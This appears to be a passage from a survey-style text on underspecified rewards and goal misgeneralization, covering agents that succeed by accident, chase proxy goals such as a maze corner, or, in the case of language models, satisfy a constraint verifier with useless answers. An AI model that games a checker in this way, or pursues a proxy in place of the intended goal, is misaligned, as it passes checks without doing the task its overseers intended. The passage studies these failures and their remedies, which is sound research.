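The policy that wrote the third program is more likely to fail than the program itself, because it may also use "more than" for "at least" in other questions. This mistake almost never matters when the numbers are large, but it can matter a great deal when they are small. In the medal table from the silver-medal question, all seven nations won at least two gold medals, but only three won more than two. If asked how many nations won at least two, the policy would answer three instead of seven.

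### Uncertainty about which task the agent faces

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which specifies the possible situations, the actions, and the effects and rewards of each action. If the agent cannot observe everything relevant about its situation, the task is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a new task is partially observable even when the agent can see all of it, because the limited set of training tasks has not taught the agent how to interpret everything it sees.

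Their argument starts with a range of possible environments, M, each with a prior probability. The training evidence, D, rules out some of them and leaves the others with probabilities P(M | D). A test then resembles a draw from the remaining environments, in which the agent must act without knowing which one it has drawn. Ghosh and colleagues call this the *epistemic POMDP*, because what the agent lacks is knowledge. If J(π, M) is the average total reward of policy π in environment M, then:

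Expected test reward of π = Σ P(M | D) J(π, M), summed over all M

The equation holds if the true environment is drawn from the assumed prior. A policy can be perfect on the training tasks and still have a low expected test reward, because the remaining environments all agree on the training tasks but can differ on other tasks.

In the maze, training on balanced instructions doesn't establish whether the star is where the normal reading puts it or where the swapped reading does. If both are equally likely for "Right Right Right Up", a policy that commits to either reading succeeds half the time. A more careful policy could go right three times and up once, then, if the attempt has not ended, go left twice and up twice. It would find the star under both readings if the limit allowed eight moves. But training on balanced instructions gives the agent no reason to learn the second half of that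 route, because both readings already reach the star without it.

This more careful policy is more likely to succeed, but it still hasn't learned what "Right" means. The theory is about the reward at test time. A policy can raise that reward by searching more widely, but this may only add another kind of accidental success.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. If its map reading works in fewer than 95% of new zoos, looking through the windows would have been better.

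In another experiment, an agent had to guess the label of a picture of clothing and lost one point for each wrong guess until it got the label right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, always gave the same answer to the same picture, so when it guessed wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating the mistake. Two modified agents, one that switched to random guesses after a mistake and one that worked through the labels by elimination, did as well as the DQN agent in training and better on new pictures.

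Suppose that, given the evidence, one label has a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. An agent that works by elimination makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. It would then choose the labels with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and make 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always chooses the likelier label never finishes in one case out of five.

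Simply adding randomness to a policy is not a reliable remedy, because the right amount depends on what the agent doesn't know. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised disagreement between them. On new levels, this method did better than PPO, another standard algorithm, in three of four video games with 200 training levels each. They also reduced the training set to 50 levels in one of the games, Maze. The PPO agent's test reward then fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

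The theory explains why the training tasks cannot narrow the possible policies to one, but it does not predict which of the remaining policies a standard learning algorithm will produce.

### Experiments with more varied training

Experiments on unseen instructions suggest that more varied training often helps, but only if the variety is relevant to the part of the task that training has left unspecified.

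Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained an agent to find objects in simulated 3D rooms that each held two objects. The agent had to go to the box when told to "find a box", and to the other object when told to find something that is not a box. During training, the agent was given positive instructions for every object but negative instructions for only some of them. The test used negative instructions for the remaining objects, and guessing would succeed half the time.

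| Words used with "not" in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained with six words, the agent did worse than chance. Told to avoid a new object, it went to that object more often than to the other one. An agent that had memorised routes or ignored the instruction should score about 50%, so the result suggests that this agent had learned a consistent but wrong rule. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat "not a box" as a name for the other objects in the negative training set. An agent can earn the full reward in training this way without learning what "not" means in general. With more words, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, possibly because a hundred separate meanings are harder to store than a single rule.

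The agent failed badly on "not" but handled other unseen instructions much better. After learning to find a set of objects and lift some of them, it lifted the rest on command with near-perfect accuracy. It also put objects it had previously only lifted on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy.

The agent's view during training can also affect how well it follows unseen instructions. Hill and colleagues compared a smaller version of the putting task in the 3D room and on a flat grid viewed from above. Training accuracy was 99% in both, but accuracy on unseen instructions was 63% in the room and 40% on the grid. When they made the grid view move with the agent, test accuracy rose to 60%, although training accuracy fell to 93%.

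Tasks that require the agent to read the instruction also take longer to learn. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' agents needed between 261,000 and 334,000 attempts to reach 99% success on a BabyAI level where the target is always the red ball, and between 903,000 and 1,114,000 on a similar level where the instruction names a different target each time. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) later reduced the number of attempts by up to a factor of three with a better network. These figures measure how many attempts learning takes, not success on unseen instructions, but they show why a designer might be tempted to use the easier level, where the agent has no reason to read the instruction.

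#### Language models and new constraints

Recent work on language models allows similar comparisons. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model earns a reward if its output passes a check by a program called a *verifier*. Verifiers work well for constraints such as a maximum number of sentences. The popular benchmark IFEval contains 25 types of constraint, and many models score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced 58 new types. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on these. The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting on the familiar constraints, but they deliberately chose difficult new ones, so overfitting probably explains only part of it.

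Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the constraints the same and changing only the numbers in them. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked at least as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

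Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a version of Tülu 3, an open language model, on the IFEval constraints and 29 further types, none of them among the 58 new ones. Its score on the new types rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Training on prompts that combined several constraints also helped, even when they contained more constraints than any test prompt. *VerIF* (2025) reports that training on only five broad types of constraint improved performance on most of the types in IFEval. Both sets include length limits and required keywords, so this is weaker evidence of transfer to unseen constraints.

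A model can score better on constraints without following the whole instruction. The verifier in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment checks only the constraint. If the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, a model can earn the reward with a useless recipe, as long as it repeats no word. After training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

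#### Variety against quantity

More training data does not make up for a lack of variety. *DIVE* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, found that adding data without adding variety mainly improved performance on familiar tasks. It did not close the gap on new tasks, and at larger scales it widened the gap on most benchmarks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports a similar pattern in early experiments, where scores on the training tasks rose during reinforcement learning while scores in unseen environments fell.

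The benefit of variety can also be very small. *Forge* (2026) compared training on ten kinds of optimisation problem with training on three, using about the same total amount of data. The average score on other kinds of task was 53.6 with ten and 53.0 with three. The paper concludes that variety matters more than quantity, but a difference of 0.6 points is weak evidence for that.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested which kind of variety in training tasks matters. They took a pretrained robot policy that follows written instructions in everyday language and trained it in simulation to pick up household objects. They used between one and 144 training tasks, each combining an object with a scene. Training on a single task made the policy worse at picking up unseen objects. With more tasks, the best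 methods raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and up to 39 points with unseen objects.

Training with one object in 16 scenes hardly improved the policy's success with unseen objects. Training with more objects helped with both unseen objects and unseen scenes. The result resembles the maze example, where more balanced instructions do not reveal the swapped words. A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object may require a different grip.

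The training method also made a large difference. The best methods learned to estimate how good each action was, while a simpler one just trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. With 64 training tasks, the simpler method improved success on those tasks but left the policy 10.6 points worse on unseen objects than before training. Imitating successful attempts copies accidental successes along with purposeful ones, but Korniak and colleagues did not check whether that caused the decline. The policy may instead have become too specialised in the grips it practised.

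More variety can be a drawback if training continues on new tasks. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, used a grid world where an agent combines objects to make a requested item. They varied the layout, the objects and the order of the steps. However, more variety in any of these reduced the drop in success when the agent moved to a new set of tasks, in some cases almost to zero. In a second environment with continuous movement, the drop was about 95 percentage points with one training task and still about 50 with 1,000.

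They then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession. With 16 layouts and 16 task structures per set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it reached only 81% on the tenth, even though the agent started each new set at about the level it had reached on the previous one. Meanwhile, its success rate on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further practice on those tasks. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agent kept improving at what all the tasks had in common but had trouble learning what was specific to each new set.

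## The maze experiment with text instructions

In their maze, Agarwal and colleagues controlled how many accidental successes each agent learned from by choosing in advance which successful routes it would practise. The experiments on varied training did not control this number.

### The mazes and the instructions

Each maze is a seven-by-seven grid with 14 deadly traps in random places and a goal in one of the four corners. The instruction describes an optimal route to the goal that avoids the traps. The agent is blind, so it has only the text to guide it, and its number of steps is limited.

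To make the task harder, Agarwal and colleagues gave the agent the words in reverse order. For "Left Up Right", the safe route is right, up, left. The agent has to learn both the reversal and the meanings of the four words from rewards. "Right Up Up Right", the example from their introduction, reads the same in both directions, so an agent could follow it correctly without having learned to reverse the words.

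The traps make the order of the moves matter. Suppose the safe route has six moves and covers seven squares, including the start, and the 14 traps are placed at random on the other 42. A route that crosses five of those 42 squares avoids every trap only about 12% of the time. When a spurious route works, it is therefore usually because of where the traps happen to be in that maze, which the agent cannot see and can barely infer from the text.

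The experiment used 300 randomly generated mazes, 240 for training and 60 for validation, and tested the agents on 300 new mazes of the same kind. Each agent had five training runs with identical settings.

### Taking search out of the experiment

In ordinary training, an agent can do badly because its search missed the instructed route, or because it found that route but also learned from spurious ones. We can't tell which happened from a low test score. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out missed routes by giving every agent a fixed *memory buffer*, a list of successful routes for each training maze. The list always included the instructed route.

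In the *oracle* condition, the memory held only the instructed routes. In the *underspecified* condition, it held the same routes plus a fixed number of spurious ones for each maze. Despite their names, both conditions used the same reward function, but an agent that practises only instructed routes learns as if only those routes were rewarded. The paper does not state how many spurious routes were added, but it mentions that an instruction had at most ten possible routes, which would mean at most nine spurious ones.

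All the agents had the same network architecture and training method. They differed in their memory and in some settings, which Agarwal and colleagues tuned separately for each condition. For example, the learning rate was 0.0093 for the underspecified agent and 0.0054 for the oracle agent. Separate tuning makes a poor choice of settings a less likely explanation for a large gap in performance.

### Why any stored route will do

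The training method, MAPO, comes from Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*. It splits all possible routes into those in the memory, B, and the rest. If π_B is the total probability that the policy gives to the stored routes, then:

Expected reward = π_B × (average reward inside B) + (1 − π_B) × (average reward outside B)

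Every stored route earns a reward of 1, so the first part equals π_B however the policy divides that probability among the stored routes.

Liang and colleagues knew that a memory could contain spurious successes. Some earlier methods trained the policy to imitate every stored success equally. They warned that this would also teach the policy to answer "what is two times two" with programs such as 2 + 2. MAPO instead lets the policy give more weight to some stored successes than others, though not necessarily to the right ones.

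MAPO also has a safeguard for the start of training, when a policy gives its stored successes so little probability that it would hardly learn from them. For example, ten six-move routes have a total probability of about 0.24% under a random policy. In the maze experiment, MAPO treated this total as at least 10%, which makes the first updates about 41 times larger. But the safeguard does not change each stored route's share of the update, so nine-tenths of the first update in this example goes to spurious routes.

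The full objective also includes a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability:

Objective = expected reward + τ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a | x) log π(a | x)

The underspecified agent trained with τ = 0.0132. If its memory held ten routes for a maze, three possible policies would score as follows:

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
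| Always the instructed route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the same spurious route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the ten routes equally often | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

The first two policies therefore score equally on the objective, and the third scores slightly better, although it takes a spurious route nine times out of ten.

The instructed routes have one advantage in that a single rule produces them all. The network uses the same parameters in every maze, so learning to reverse the words in one maze helps in the other 239. Spurious routes depend on the positions of the traps, and the network has to memorise many of them separately. This difference probably explains why the underspecified agent still learned a good deal about the instructions.

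### Results

At test time, the agent produces one route per maze by taking the most likely move at each step. The table gives the average success rate over the five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Memory | Training mazes | Validation mazes | New test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed routes only (oracle) | about 100% | 95.7% (1.3) | 92.6% (1.0) |
| Instructed and spurious routes (underspecified) | about 100% | 73.0% (3.4) | 69.8% (2.5) |

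The spurious routes lowered the test score by 22.8 percentage points. The oracle agent failed in about 22 of 300 new mazes, and the underspecified agent failed in about 91. Two other agents, which combined the larger memory with a learned auxiliary reward, scored in between.

The gap is much larger than the variation between runs. The standard deviations do not include the effect of using a different set of mazes, but with 300 test mazes this effect is unlikely to account for more than a few points.

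Training scores did not reveal the problem because they only measure whether agents reach the goal. The agents had 8,000 passes through the training mazes to learn a route for each, and every stored route reaches the goal every time. The validation score does show that something is wrong, but ordinary overfitting to a small training set could also explain a drop from 100% to 73%. The oracle agent lost only about four points on the same mazes, which shows that most of the drop came from the spurious routes. Developers rarely have such a comparison because it requires knowing the instructed route for every training task.

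The test score also counts only arrivals, so some of the underspecified agent's successes in new mazes may have been accidental. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often the agents' routes matched the instructions, or what the failed routes looked like. It is therefore unclear from the scores how much of the harm came from memorised routes and how much from a consistent wrong rule.

### How many accidental successes a search collects

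The experiment shows that spurious routes in the memory can do serious harm even when the memory also contains the instructed route, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect in ordinary training, where the search determines what goes into the memory. A search might find fewer spurious routes than the experimenters added, since the traps block so many, or it might miss the instructed route.

Collecting more successes can even help. In semantic parsing, Agarwal and colleagues tried a wider search that stored more successful programs, spurious or not. Accuracy on WikiSQL, a benchmark of questions about tables, rose from 72.4% to 74.2%. The wider search found a successful program for some questions that previously had none, which may have outweighed the harm from extra spurious programs. This benefit could not appear in the maze experiment because every agent already had the instructed route.

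*FAPO* (2025) estimates how common a similar problem is in language models. It studies *flawed positives*, which are responses that reach the correct final answer by faulty reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, these made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses from several models. The share fell considerably during training but never reached zero. The paper concludes that flawed positives help the model improve quickly at first but can later keep it from learning to reason reliably. Not every flawed positive is a spurious trajectory in the sense used for the maze, since a solution may follow the right method but contain a slip that doesn't affect the answer.

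A memory's contents also depend on how long it keeps old attempts. *Bad Habits* (2023) trained agents in small grid worlds without text instructions, where some clues predict the reward only along the agent's usual routes. In one world, the study compared a memory of 100,000 experiences with one that kept only the latest 10,000. The agent with the smaller memory did worse away from its usual routes, because its memory soon held little except those routes. Having the agent keep making occasional random moves helped in that world but was not enough in another. A memory that fills up during training can therefore become more misleading over time, whereas the one in the maze experiment never changed.

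### More spurious solutions for each task

Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the number of spurious routes, so their results cannot show whether one spurious route would do as much harm as nine. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers can list in advance many of the solutions that produce the right answer.

Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, trained models to find answers in a text when the same answer appears in several places and usually only one of them is relevant. They compared two training rules. Marginal likelihood, like the maze objective without its entropy bonus, is indifferent between the listed solutions. *Hard EM* trains the model only on whichever listed solution it currently finds likeliest. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they then loosened the matching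 rule so that each question had more solutions on its list. The scores measure how closely the model's answers overlap with the reference answers:

| Training rule | 4.3 solutions per question | 7.1 solutions per question |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 56.07 | 51.14 |
| Hard EM | 58.77 | 57.97 |

With the longer lists, the score fell by about five points for marginal likelihood and by less than one for hard EM. Because the questions stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that additional wrong solutions do more harm, and that how much more depends on the training rule. The comparison with the maze is inexact because many of the added passages matched the answer less well and were not full successes.

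Hard EM relies on the probabilities the model already assigns to solutions, which helps when the model tends towards the correct one and does damage otherwise. Its success is therefore compatible with the results of Guu and colleagues, who often did better by giving unlikely programs more weight. On WikiSQL, the hard EM model of Min and colleagues answered 7,110 of 8,421 questions correctly. For 88.5% of those answers, or about 75% of all questions, its query was exactly the one the human annotators had written.

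Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, tried the same rule on a much harder training set. They selected the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the most listed solutions, an average of about 1,555 each, compared with 315 in the full set. After training on this set, hard EM produced the annotated query for less than 14% of questions. Besides having more spurious solutions, the harder set was less than a fifth the size of the full one, and questions with many solutions also tend to be more complex.

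Shao and colleagues also developed a method that favours solutions from which a second model can reconstruct the question. A model trained this way on the hard set answered 68.4% of test questions correctly but produced the annotated query for only 45.6%. Some of the other queries may have been equally valid, but the difference shows how much scoring by answers can overstate purposeful success.

### Larger training sets and pretrained models

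The maze agents had no pretraining and practised on only 240 mazes. More mazes would provide more evidence for the word-reversing rule, but they would also add spurious routes if each new maze had its own. The experiment did not vary the number of mazes, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Pretraining could help if it gave the model an early preference for solutions that fit the question. Shao and colleagues tested this by training BART, a pretrained language model, with hard EM on their hard WikiSQL set. The model then had to pick the correct query from up to ten candidates. It did about as well as the specialised parser they had used before, which chose correctly about 62% of the time. That parser scored 80% to 87% when trained with their method. BART is small by current standards, so this result does not rule out a benefit from much larger models.

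*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) found the same problem in larger language models, including some with seven billion parameters, that trained on their own correct solutions to math problems. Training on correct solutions alone often made a model rely more on spurious steps, which appeared to lead to the right answer but did not work on new problems, and this hurt its test performance. Adding incorrect solutions to the training data reduced this reliance, provided that the method accurately estimated how much each step contributed to success.

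The maze agents also learned from a memory that contained only successes. But failed attempts might help them less, because a spurious route reaches the goal every time the agent repeats it in the same maze. Comparing the route with failures would show that it works in that maze, but not that it doesn't follow the instruction.

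## Maze agents that learn a location instead of a goal

In the maze with text instructions, a spurious route worked because of where the traps happened to be, and the next maze had its traps elsewhere. A coincidence can also hold in every training task, in which case no training episode exposes it and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help.

### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues built such a case from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In the Maze game, the agent controls a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The agent sees the maze as a picture and gets no written instruction, because the goal is always the cheese. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, and trained an agent on 100,000 mazes. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent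 ignored it and went to the top right corner.

The agent could still find its way through new mazes, so it had not simply memorised routes. But "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" require the same moves in every training maze, so training on more mazes like these would not have taught the agent to tell the two goals apart.

Langosco and colleagues also let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region in the top right, and widened that region in steps from 1 to 16 squares across. The agent did better with cheese in random places as the region widened, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because the corner had become an imperfect guide to the cheese. Agents may combine the two rules by going to the top right region first and looking for the cheese there, which earns the full reward at any width as long as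 the cheese never appears outside the region.

### In what sense the success is accidental

The reward in these mazes is correct, and the agent does reach the intended object. An agent looking for the cheese would take the same route, so the route is not spurious in the way that a₃ was. Only the policy's success is accidental, because it depends on a regularity in the training set, and the policy fails when the cheese is moved.

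A better reward for routes would therefore not help. In the text maze, practising only the instructed routes raised the test score by 22.8 points. Restricting practice in the same way here would remove nothing, because the agent's routes are already the right ones.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. Whether it does depends on which rule the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or come up more often. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to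 collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) present a theory predicting that training moves agents from simple policies with high *regret* (the shortfall from the best possible reward) to complex policies with low regret. They observed such stages in a grid world. If going to the corner is the simpler policy, it already has no regret in the training mazes, so training does not push the agent towards a more complex one.

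### CoinRun

In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

The success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. But an agent that runs to the right will pick up many coins because they are in its way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would still get it. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

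The coin had always been next to a wall, so they also tested which stand-in for the coin the agent had learned. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall". The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it, so the critic had learned a different stand-in from the part that chooses actions.

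Placing the coin at random in 2% of this game's training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The cheese in the maze had to be spread much more widely, probably because the two games are laid out differently. An agent that runs right and takes the coin when it sees it will pass through the whole level, whereas a mouse on its way to the top right never visits most of the maze.

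### Colour or shape

Features other than location can stand in for a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is a success or a failure depends on whether the designer meant "yellow things" or "lines".

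*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that the agent generally preferred colour. Shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference in a smaller maze and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents trained on the yellow line still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem.

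The network receives colour as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line with either. An agent that uses the red grid can see the yellow gem but not a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line had learned to use the green grid. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes, so it was arbitrary which grid an agent learned to use. Retraining could therefore change an agent's behaviour in the test without changing its training score.

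Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a wider variety of goals and test objects. They trained 298 agents, many on two goals in succession, to find objects such as a red cross, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although training had never rewarded one object over the other in most of these pairs. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier result. Each agent had only one training run, which is a weakness because the seed can matter a lot, but the large number of similar agents partly makes up for it.

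Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight, and the weights of an object's features add up to its value. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed value. The table works through a simplified version where that value is 1, all weights start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn:

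| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the second stage, "red" has become stronger, "cross" has kept its weight, and "ring" has gained only half what it would have gained alone. The simplified agent would choose its old goal over its new one. Brown and Young found all three effects in their trained agents' weights. The order of the stages mattered less overall, since a version of their model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

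### Inside a cheese-maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had appeared at random within the top right 5 × 5 region. They collected about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the agent came to a fork where the paths to the cheese and the top right corner split.

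The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it was not just heading for the corner. But networks trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never went after cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 region.

Whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, and the straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for path length. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network had several goals and that the context determined which one it pursued. A single rule that weighs the cheese against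 the corner would also fit these statistics, so changing the network itself gives stronger evidence.

A layer about halfway through the network arranges its activity in 128 grids, or *channels*, and 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards a place the researchers chose.

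This control was only partial. It worked less well far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels. The network therefore probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the agent's internal activity changed when they removed the cheese from a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go to the corner, and doing both produced both effects, so the agent had at least two aims that the researchers could influence separately. However, adding the cheese pattern did not attract the agent more strongly to the cheese, and subtracting the corner pattern did not keep it away from the corner.

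Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their CoinRun agent, unlike the maze agent, had no internal representation of its goal, the coin. This difference makes sense if the coin was always at the end of the level in training, because the agent then had no need to track it, whereas the cheese moved around within its region.

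The finding also limits one possible remedy, which is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues found that this consistently improved the agent's performance. But when requests for help were based on the agent's internal state, they came only after it had made mistakes.

### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct the cheese-maze agent without training it on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They paused training after two-thirds of the 75 million steps and showed some of the agent's routes to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. In 80% of queries, the response included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training.

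The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of routes. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and finished training the agent in the original mazes, using this model in place of the original reward.

When the cheese was moved, the agent did better than one trained only on the ordinary reward at seven of ten region sizes, and about equally well at the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where every route to the corner is also a route to the cheese. A reward model may have learned to penalise going to the corner without the cheese, but this never happens in those training mazes. The benefit shrank at larger sizes because the ordinary agent already did fairly well.

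GPT-4 judged whether 100 routes reached the cheese, as half of them did, and was right 77% of the time, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A model can therefore give useful feedback on a task it can rarely do. The feedback still required mazes with the cheese in new places, although the agent's further training did not use them.

### Training on mazes that maximise regret

Designers who can train on such mazes can also try to make them more common. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how common they need to be. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner still succeeds in at least 99% of them, so learning about the cheese can raise its average reward by at most 1%. Training may stop before the agent makes that small improvement.

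Their remedy is to choose mazes by regret. If V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in maze θ, then:

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′

A policy that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore keep choosing the ones where the agent fails.

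In theory, training to minimize worst-case regret rules out this failure. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training that gets within ε of zero therefore produces a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible in any maze, however rare that maze was in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid-world games. When training mazes were chosen at random, the agent in the cheese maze learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. The threshold was about the same in a version of Keys and Chests, and about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower rates.

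The best method also made small changes to high-regret mazes to create new ones. With exact regret values, it worked in all three games at every nonzero rate tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But exact values require solving each maze, which is rarely possible outside such simple games. When it estimated regret from the best score so far, it did worse than random selection in Keys and Chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates were misleading.

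If no training maze separated the two goals, the method could succeed only if its changes to the mazes could create one that did. It also needs a reward that is reliable in the new mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. When the reward is underspecified, as in the text maze, a spurious route that reaches the star has no regret, so the method would have to find another maze in which the same policy fails.

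## Navigation agents that reach the goal without following the route

In the cheese maze, the goal was in the same place in every training task. A widely used benchmark for navigation by written instruction has a similar coincidence, because the route each instruction describes is also the shortest way to the goal. An agent that takes the right route may have followed the description, or it may only have worked out where the goal was and taken the shortest way to it.

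### The Room-to-Room task

Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built a simulator from 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 buildings. The agent sees the view from its current position and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. Its instruction might be to go up the stairs, turn right, pass the bathroom and stop next to the bed.

The Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset has 21,567 instructions for 7,189 routes. Each route is the shortest path between a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and takes four to six moves. Paid workers wrote the instructions by describing the routes. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal.

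This score is underspecified because it depends only on the agent's final position. On R2R, even checking the agent's whole route may not reveal the problem. Suppose an agent picks out "next to the bed" and takes the shortest path to the nearest bed. If that is the right bed, the agent follows exactly the described route without using the words about the stairs or the bathroom. The same agent would fail to follow an instruction that described a detour.

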